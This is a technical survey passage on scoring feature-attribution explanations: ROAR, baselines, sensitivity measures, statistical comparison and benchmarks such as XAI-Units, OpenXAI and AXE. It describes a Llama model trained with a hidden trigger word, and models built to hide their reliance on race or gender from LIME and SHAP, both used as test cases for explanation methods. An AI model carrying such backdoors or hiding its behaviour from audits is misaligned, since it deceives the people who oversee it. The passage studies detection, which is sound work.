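It can be fair to score an explanation method with the same perturbation it was optimised for, if that is the perturbation the user cares about. Yeh and colleagues trained image classifiers that relied on either a picture or its caption, each of which filled half of the image. Sixteen participants used explanations to infer which half mattered. They were right 88% of the time with an attribution optimised for removing one half at a time, and 47% to 53% of the time with three gradient-based methods. Removing a half tests whether the classifier relies on it, which is what participants had to infer, so the method that scored best on this test was also the most useful to them.

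A user should therefore choose the perturbation to suit the intended use, before seeing any scores. A claim that one method is generally better needs support from several perturbations, including some that none of the methods uses. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* partly meets this requirement by evaluating 1,000 images with two perturbations.

### Unfamiliar inputs and ROAR

Removing features can produce unrealistic inputs, as it does for marginal Shapley values. The model's output may then fall because the input is unrealistic, even if the removed features carried little information.

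Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, their network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels held most of the information needed to recognise the objects.

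Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Calculate attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other shares, and train several networks for each share.

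Accuracy should fall faster than with a random ranking. On three photograph datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, did much better.

A test on artificial data shows the benefit of retraining. Only four of the 16 features were informative, and Hooker and colleagues ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell early, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining (ROAR), accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

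Choosing replacement values that disturb the model less takes less computation. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because a patch on a plain background can create false evidence, as when an oval patch might look like a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### Retraining changes the model

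ROAR scores an attribution on a series of new models, not on the model it explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the results are therefore more informative about the dataset than about the original model. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the features may have been unimportant, or other features may carry the same information. In the second case, accuracy should drop sharply once the test has removed all the duplicates.

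This reply is only partly convincing. Suppose a lender's model uses debt and ignores the number of credit cards, and the two features are nearly interchangeable. An accurate attribution ranks debt first. But a new model trained without debt can use the number of cards instead and predict almost as well, so the accurate attribution gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that explicitly select features, and advise removing the features the model ignores before retraining.

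An attribution can also score well without describing the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this by blurring attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels.

This is probably because blurring makes the removed pixels form solid blocks. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area, although neither choice used any information about the model.

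The shape of the removed area can also distort scores in the other direction. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a network on only the outlines of the removed pixels and found that they contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images. A retrained network can use these outlines to stay accurate after the important pixels are gone. ROAD, the paper's variant of ROAR, makes the outlines harder to detect by filling the gaps with noisy combinations of neighbouring pixels. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores as well, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

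ROAR is therefore a reasonable test for a scientist who wants to find informative features in a dataset. A lender has to explain a decision by one particular model, so a test that doesn't retrain the model is better, even though some of the altered inputs will be unlike the training data.

### How the baseline can choose the winner

If the model stays fixed, the result depends on what replaces the removed features. Suppose a risk score is 0.10 times debt plus 0.04 times missed payments, and an applicant has 1 unit of debt and 4 missed payments. The gradient is 0.10 for debt and 0.04 for missed payments, so it ranks debt first. Gradient times input is 0.10 and 0.16, so it ranks missed payments first. The table gives the deletion curves for two ways of changing a feature.

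| Change to each feature | Debt first (gradient) | Missed payments first (gradient times input) | Better deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.26, 0.16, 0 | 0.26, 0.10, 0 | Gradient times input |
| Lower by one unit | 0.26, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.22, 0.12 | Gradient |

Both attributions are exact, and the model is as simple as possible.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for all linear models. With a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which hides random parts of an image, get the best deletion scores. With added random noise, they report that the gradient and SmoothGrad score best. This second result has a sign error. When the weights are positive, noise between 0 and 1 raises the output on average, so changing the features with the largest weights first gives the worst deletion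 score. The result would be correct if the test rewarded a faster rise in the output. The broader conclusion that the best method depends on the baseline still holds, because the best order for changing features depends on the weights alone with added noise and on the weights times the inputs with a zero baseline.

Picard and colleagues also tested 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 image classifier with 11 baselines, including constant colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and changes to the image's frequencies. The methods' ranking by deletion score varied greatly with the baseline. A second test, with 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer and nine baselines, gave the same result.

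The insertion ranking was much more stable for the ResNet50, but for a poor reason. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from familiar ones. The insertion score therefore mainly rewards the method that makes the image recognisable soonest. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, and adds that sharply focused maps tend to do well on deletion and more diffuse maps on insertion. Picard and colleagues compared 12 methods using ten baselines and found that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score also gave a ranking that depended on the baseline.

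No existing baseline both removed the information and kept the images familiar. Realistic fills can also restore the information that was removed. For example, if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a realistic fill will paint the snow back in. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that makes the activations entering the network's final layer zero. This gave a better compromise than the 11 standard baselines, but it requires a different image for each network.

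A lender can often use the explanation's baseline for the test. If the attribution compares an applicant with approved applicants, the test should replace removed values with those of approved applicants.

### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

A faithfulness score depends on other choices besides the baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight criteria in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining the results. ROAR falls outside this framework because it changes the model.

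Infidelity tests whether the attribution scores match the changes in output. Deletion-style criteria test whether changing the top features changes the output. Insertion-style criteria test whether the top features are enough to support the output without the rest.

Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model that separates these claims. Its output is 20 for the input being explained. The table shows scores for three attributions. Infidelity is measured by removing one feature at a time, and the other criteria use the top two features.

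| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Output lost with only the top two kept (lower is better) | Output lost with the top two removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation method scores best on each criterion. All the scores are exact, so more samples would not change this. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model.

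They apply this to American lenders' rejection notices, which must state the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley contributions relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Credit history and credit use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

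Testing one factor at a time would catch this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a universal rule for interactions, but they argue that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender rejected this application instead of approving it.

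### Max-sensitivity and the source of a change

Max-sensitivity measures stability under small changes to the input. Yeh and colleagues define it as the largest change in the attribution within a distance r:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

An attribution that never changes gets a perfect score of zero, so a low value does not show that an attribution is good. A high value may be correct, because a small change in savings can move an applicant across a threshold in the model. An explainer that left out the resulting jump in the attribution would be less faithful.

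Sensitivity can fall without any loss of faithfulness. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Using both scores helps distinguish useful smoothing from an explanation that ignores the model.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to separate the explainer's weaknesses from the model's. They noticed that adding noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image could make a network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, so changes in the explanations of those copies might be justified. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), uses only inputs to which the model responds similarly:

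$$\text{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert_2\quad\text{where}\quad |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\ \ \lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_2\le\rho$$

Here g is the attribution, F_y is the score for the predicted class before conversion to a probability, and x̃ is a similar input in the same class. Kiourti and colleagues produce such inputs by training a separate image generator for each image they explain. This took about 46 seconds for a small image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

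One study compared attribution methods on accurate and deliberately undertrained networks for three image datasets. On one dataset, a conventional sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the accurate network but fourth for the undertrained one. On each dataset, OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

That consistency is encouraging but does not prove that OSR isolates the explainer. OSR is defined using raw distances, so a method that reports larger numbers will tend to have a larger OSR for any model. The examples also used a loose limit, δ = 5. Changing one class score by 5, with the others fixed, changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 150.

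Even a strict limit would leave a problem, because the same output can depend on different features. If the output is the larger of two features, the inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) both give 1.01. The gradient's attribution correctly moves entirely from the first feature to the second, but OSR counts this change as a fault in the explainer.

### The scores are sampled too

A score can change with the inputs, the replacement values, the random perturbations and the explainer's seed. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared attribution rankings with random orderings on 30 sales series. Across five redraws of the background data, the attribution rankings outscored random orderings by 0.216 to 0.263 for deletion and 0.269 to 0.284 for insertion. The advantage was statistically significant every time. These ranges do not include the uncertainty from choosing those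 30 series.

Noise in an attribution also worsens its infidelity. When the test removes one feature at a time, an unbiased estimator's infidelity rises on average by the mean variance of its attributions. In the loan example, a standard error of 0.05 per feature would add 0.0025 to the 0.0083 for exact Shapley values. A method can therefore score worse than another because it used too few samples, so each method needs enough samples before the comparison. The test should also draw its own background rows, so that it does not share the explainer's errors.

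Software usually estimates max-sensitivity from random points in the neighbourhood of the input, so it can miss the true maximum. If the attribution changes sharply in only a tenth of the neighbourhood, 20 random points will miss that region 12% of the time. If the explainer has no noise, the estimate can't exceed the true maximum, and adding points can raise it but never lower it, so two methods should get the same number of points. With a sampled explainer, the largest change also includes noise, which the user can measure by rerunning the explainer on the unchanged input.

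To compare two methods, the user should score both on the same inputs with the same perturbations:

1. For each input, average any repeated scores, so that each method has one score per input.
2. Subtract one method's score from the other's to get a difference for each input.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation s of the n differences.
4. The 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n. With few inputs, the multiplier should come from the t-distribution.

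*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports average insertion scores on small photographs of 0.61 for RISE and 0.58 for XRAI, a method that ranks regions of an image. Both have a standard deviation of 0.21, which is far larger than the gap of 0.03, but much of that spread may come from images that are easy or hard for both methods. If there were 100 images and the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the per-image differences would have a standard deviation of 0.21 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.133.

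| Design | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same 100 images for both methods | 0.013 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Different 100 images for each method | 0.030 | −0.029 to 0.089 |

Only the paired comparison shows that RISE is ahead. Estimating the gap to within 0.01 would take about 680 images.

If a few images have extreme differences, a bootstrap is safer. The user draws n images with replacement, keeping each image's two scores together, calculates the mean difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those means. Comparing 12 methods involves 66 pairs, so the user also needs to correct for multiple tests. Each interval applies only to the baseline used to compute the scores, so a second baseline needs a separate interval.

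ROAR scores need repeated training runs as well as many test images. Suppose a user trains five networks for each of two methods, and the accuracies within each group have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/5), or 0.25 points. With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31, so a gap smaller than about 0.6 points could be due to training randomness alone.

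## Testing explanation methods and their scores against known answers

Faithfulness scores are computed without knowing the correct attribution, so a high score may come from the choice of perturbation instead of the quality of the explanation. Some benchmarks provide known answers, either by building a model whose use of each feature is known or by planting the relevant features in artificial data. These benchmarks have exposed faults in explanation methods and software. But a correct attribution can still be counted as wrong under these benchmarks, and the scores also need testing.

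### Hand-built models and planted features

In a hand-built model, the developer chooses the weights and so knows which features the model uses. With planted features, the developer writes the rule that produces the labels and then trains a model on the data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that the first approach gives a known answer about the model, while the second gives one about the process that generated the data. An explanation should describe the model, even if the model relies on the wrong features.

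The features that determine the labels can differ from those a model uses when several features carry the same information. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A trained model may use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D is then scored as wrong because the answer key lists A and B.

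In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the shapes. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients put 95% of the attribution on the shape. When some shapes appeared mostly on particular backgrounds, that share fell to 53%, because the network had learned to use the background. The answer key counts only attribution on the shape as correct, so the score fell even though the explanation probably described the network correctly.

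Knowing the model does not determine the correct attribution either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a component's true importance as the drop in output when that component alone is removed. Their images are artificial, so they can delete a bird's wings without leaving a patch that distorts the model's output. But this definition is the same as occlusion, so exact Shapley values count as errors whenever they differ from the occlusion values, as in the three-feature loan example.

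### XAI-Units and the conflicting-features test

XAI-Units is modelled on software unit tests, each of which checks one small behaviour. It pairs artificial tabular data with hand-built neural networks that each do one thing, such as adding up weighted features or computing a logical AND. It also includes image and text tests that use trained models.

One test uses features that cancel each other. Suppose a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk by 0.10, but a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug cancels this effect. A patient with both then has the same predicted risk as if neither were present. The benchmark's answer key adds the temperature first and the drug second, so it assigns −0.10 to the temperature and +0.10 to the drug.

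| | Temperature | Drug | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 |

Integrated gradients misses the conflict because the cancellation switches off the neuron that carries both features, so the gradient is zero along the whole path. Its attributions still add up to the correct total of zero. The Shapley values reveal the conflict, but they average the credit over both orders in which the features can enter, while the answer key uses only one order. They therefore have a nonzero error even when computed exactly.

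Lee and colleagues ran the test with ten ordinary features and ten that cancel them, using 1,000 inputs and five trials. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored them against the same known answers. DeepLIFT, one of the methods in the table, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

| Method | Error, hand-built network | Error, trained network |
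|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME with Lasso | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| LIME with ordinary regression | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

The gradient-based methods did better on the trained networks, probably because these networks spread the cancellation over many neurons. However, the trained networks' outputs had a mean squared error of 0.160, so the answer key did not describe the networks exactly.

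The test ranks KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling at opposite ends, although with the same baseline they estimate the same quantity, however nonlinear the model is. The difference between 0.470 and 0.055 is therefore approximation error, and more samples should remove most of it. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's result to fitting a linear model to a nonlinear function, but that doesn't explain the difference, since nonlinearity doesn't change what KernelSHAP estimates.

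Unit tests are best at finding software faults. In one test, some features had no effect on a classifier's probabilities, so they should have received no credit. DeepLIFT's error fell from 62.9 to zero after Lee and colleagues corrected how Captum, a popular explanation library, handled the classifier's outputs. A faithfulness score on a real dataset would probably not have revealed the cause.

An explanation method's score can depend greatly on the model being explained. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a rare trigger word. On the version with the stronger training, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000 for finding the trigger, while Shapley sampling scored 0.669 and integrated gradients scored 0.040. On the other version, no method scored above 0.078.

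### OpenXAI and its answer key

OpenXAI is a benchmark for tabular data with six explanation methods, eleven scores and public leaderboards. Its data generator makes all features independent within well-separated clusters to keep a trained model from using the wrong features. Each cluster has its own list of relevant features and weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the relevant features and weights assigned to each cluster.

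In later work, Lee and colleagues object that the guarantee requires the most accurate possible model, which ordinary training may not produce. They also list OpenXAI as having no available ground truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise tabular benchmarks more generally for defining importance without reference to the model, or for giving every input the same answer.

For logistic regression on real data, OpenXAI uses the model's coefficients as the key. These are the results for 1,000 applicants in HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features:

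| Method | Share of top features correct | Rank correlation with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 |
| Random numbers | 0.149 | 0.002 |

SHAP scores barely better than random on OpenXAI because the benchmark uses the model's coefficients as the answer key. The plain gradient is proportional to those coefficients, so it is guaranteed to score best, while SHAP also depends on how far the applicant is from the average. If debt has the largest coefficient but an applicant's debt is exactly average, SHAP correctly gives debt an attribution of zero in a linear model, and OpenXAI counts that as a mistake.

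Integrated gradients also scored 1.000 on both measures. With a zero baseline, its ranking for a logistic regression should match that of gradient times input. The benchmark's version therefore seems to leave out the multiplication by the difference from the baseline. This changes what the method measures, and readers can't tell from the name on the leaderboard alone.

### Sanity checks by model randomisation

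A simpler test does not require known answers. It replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, recomputes the attribution for the same input, and compares it with the original attribution. If the two are nearly the same, the attribution cannot depend much on what the model learned. A related version retrains the model on shuffled labels.

In the best-known result, which Elangovan and Ting recount, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that guided backpropagation acted like an edge detector, highlighting outlines in the image whatever the model's weights were. Such a map can look convincing because a person would expect a dog classifier to use the dog's outline.

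Passing the model randomisation test shows only that the attributions respond to the model's weights. If software swapped the attributions of payment history and savings in every explanation, it would still pass, because the attributions would change with the model. Pure noise would pass too, so the user should also measure the noise floor by rerunning the explanation on the unchanged model. If those reruns have a rank correlation of only 0.15 with each other, a correlation of 0.10 with the randomised model is almost no evidence that the attributions respond to the weights.

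*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* describes these checks as more useful for deep learning than for tabular models. That seems right for exact Shapley values, which depend on the model by definition, but the checks could still catch software that explains an old copy of the model.

### AXE and models that predict alike

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) rejects both answer keys and perturbation scores. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons, and the paper argues that a fixed answer key hides those differences. For example, a linear model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 has the same ranking and signs as one with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, so OpenXAI's agreement scores would give any explanation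 the same mark for both. This criticism of those scores is fair, but a score that compared sizes would distinguish the models.

They object to perturbation scores because these run the model on artificial inputs. Their alternative, AXE, uses only real rows:

1. Take the top n features from an applicant's explanation.
2. Find the k applicants in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone.
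3. Predict the model's decision for this applicant from its decisions for those k.
4. Repeat for every applicant, and report how often the prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that use race or gender for real people but switch to a harmless feature on artificial inputs, which hides the bias from LIME or SHAP. They wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and others a harmless one, and checked which scored higher. They compared AXE with two perturbation scores from OpenXAI, PGI and PGU. PGI measures how much the output changes when the supposedly important features change, and PGU does the same for the supposedly unimportant ones.

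| Score | Models for which a decoy scored as well or better | Protected feature, one COMPAS model | Decoy feature, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGU, sign reversed | 7 of 10 | −0.091 | −0.077 |
| PGI | 3 of 10 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| AXE | 0 of 10 | 0.968 | 0.761 |

For two other COMPAS models, PGI scored the protected feature above the decoy but below features that were neither protected nor decoys. Counting these cases as failures raises PGI's total from three to five, while AXE's stays at zero.

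The test suits AXE well, because each model's decisions on real people depend on a single feature, and neighbours who share that feature nearly always get the same decision. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the decision, not whether the model uses it. If a lender's model uses only debt, but the number of credit cards tracks debt perfectly, an explanation that attributes the decision to cards will score as well as one that attributes it to debt. AXE therefore cannot resolve the case of A and B against C and D that makes planted answers unreliable. It also doesn't take into account the signs and sizes of the attributions.

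### Whether different scores agree

A score could be unreliable because it changes when someone repeats the measurement, or because it disagrees with other scores that are supposed to measure the same property.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) studied agreement using LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It covers 7,560 combinations across several network designs and nine datasets of images, 3D medical scans and point clouds.

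Researchers ranked the methods by each score and tested whether a method's ranks varied less across scores than random ranks would. For KernelSHAP, expected gradients and one other SHAP variant, the scores agreed in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, gradient times input and two other methods, the ranks varied significantly less than random ones in only about 27% of cases. On images, occlusion ranked second of 17 by one faithfulness score and 16th by another. A method based on the attention weights of transformer networks ranked first by the ROAD score and last by the sufficiency score.

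Klein and colleagues recommend using many scores, ranking the methods separately by each one, and reporting the spread of ranks along with the average. This is better than averaging raw scores in different units, but it relies on each score adding information. In the results for 3D scans, three of the eleven faithfulness scores produced the same ranking of all 17 methods. That ranking mostly follows the order in which the paper lists the methods, possibly because the software broke ties by position. Dropping the three scores changes the average rank of expected gradients from 7.0 to 5.5 and that of the attention-based method from 6.2 to 8.1, which reverses their order.

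Scores can agree with one another without being valid. LATEC's three complexity scores agreed almost perfectly, but they rated compact, localised maps as more complex than scattered ones. Klein and colleagues distrust this result and suggest that all three scores share the flaw of treating each pixel separately and ignoring whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

The benchmark's main recommendation, to start with expected gradients, holds better for images than for point clouds. On point clouds, expected gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, while LIME had the best average at 5.2. On images, LIME ranked close to last.

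### Whether a score gives the same answer twice

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested the scores used to evaluate explanation methods on uncertainty attributions, which explain why a model is unsure of a prediction. They ran a network many times, switching off random parts each time, and computed feature attributions for each output. They used the variance of each feature's attribution across runs as its contribution to the uncertainty. They used wine ratings with 11 features and images of handwritten digits, with 100 inputs in each of five splits.

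They first repeated each attribution with new seeds and compared the results by cosine similarity and rank correlation. For SHAP on the wine data, the average cosine similarity was 0.964, but the rank correlation was 0.005. This can happen when the attribution values are nearly equal. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.5. A user who needs the order of the features therefore can't judge whether that order is stable from cosine similarity.

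Schiller and colleagues then tested whether each score ranks the methods in the same order from one input to the next, and whether it ranks the inputs from easy to hard in the same order for different methods. Both results are rank correlations, so 1 means perfect agreement.

| Score | Data | Same order of methods | Same inputs easy or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping, a deletion score | Wine | 0.845 | 0.821 |
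| Feature flipping | Digits | 0.261 | 0.036 |
| Relative input stability | Wine | 0.136 | 0.074 |
| Relative input stability | Digits | 0.280 | 0.399 |

Feature flipping was reliable on one dataset and nearly useless on the other, so a reliability result for one dataset may not carry over to another. The first column of results matters more for choosing a method for general use, because a score that ranks the methods differently on every input cannot identify the best one overall. Low values in the second column may only mean that the methods work differently.

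The study also tested the scores against a known answer. LIME and SHAP should do worse than gradient methods, because the variance formula does not hold for explainers that use random sampling. Most scores on the wine data matched this expectation, but feature flipping showed only a small difference, and relative input stability ranked SHAP best. When the network used dropout, SHAP scored 4.5 on relative input stability and the next best method scored 24.1. The two scores that measure whether uncertainty reaches the right features were almost uncorrelated.

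### Tests with the Quantus toolkit

Quantus is a software toolkit with more than 30 scores for evaluating explanations. According to Elangovan and Ting, work with it has shown that results depend heavily on the choice of score and its settings.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* used Quantus to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (occlusion) on 32 datasets. Two of the scores were meant to measure faithfulness. The table gives averages for inputs that all models classified correctly, where the models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 70% to 75%.

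| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 |

Feature ablation does far better than the other two methods on the first score, but all three are almost equal on the second. The study suggests that the first score favours feature ablation because the score and the method perturb features in a similar way.

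KernelSHAP's results may also have been worse because it used too few samples. It used 200 per explanation, although the datasets averaged 93 features and one had 1,776. A regression cannot determine 1,776 coefficients from 200 samples, so the study partly measures approximation error.

Simple arithmetic can also reveal problems in a benchmark. The study reports both the average and the largest change in an explanation under small perturbations. For the most accurate models, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.374 and its maximum sensitivity was 0.344. A maximum cannot be below the average of the same numbers, so the two scores must come from different perturbations or be on different scales.

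### Choosing a benchmark and reading a leaderboard

The right benchmark depends on what the user needs to find out:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Does the software compute the method correctly? | Hand-built models, as in XAI-Units |
| Which estimator of Shapley values is most accurate? | Exact Shapley values, such as those for shapiq's games |
| Does the method describe a lender's current model? | That model, with perturbations that match the intended use |
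| Would the method reveal hidden use of race or gender? | Models built to hide it, as in the test of AXE |
| Does the method find informative features in data? | Planted features, with several trained models |

For hand-built models, the user should read how the answer key is defined before looking at the results. If the key is based on occlusion and the user wants Shapley values, a low score is expected. With planted features, the user should also confirm that the trained model relies on them, for example by changing each one and checking the output.

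*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) recommends testing methods on the user's own task instead of relying on general benchmarks. It suggests a pilot study with many scores and few images, followed by a detailed comparison of the best methods. As controls, the pilot should include a random attribution and a good attribution with some of its values deliberately swapped. A score that cannot distinguish these controls from the original good attribution is not worth using in the detailed comparison.

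A top leaderboard position shows only that one implementation, with particular settings, had the best average on that score for those models and data. This helps in deciding which methods to try first, but it does not show that the method will suit a different model or that any single explanation is correct. Small leads may be noise unless the leaderboard reports paired differences and their uncertainty. A low position can be equally misleading. KernelSHAP's last place in the conflicting-features test came from its approximation error, and SHAP's near-random score on HELOC came from the answer key.
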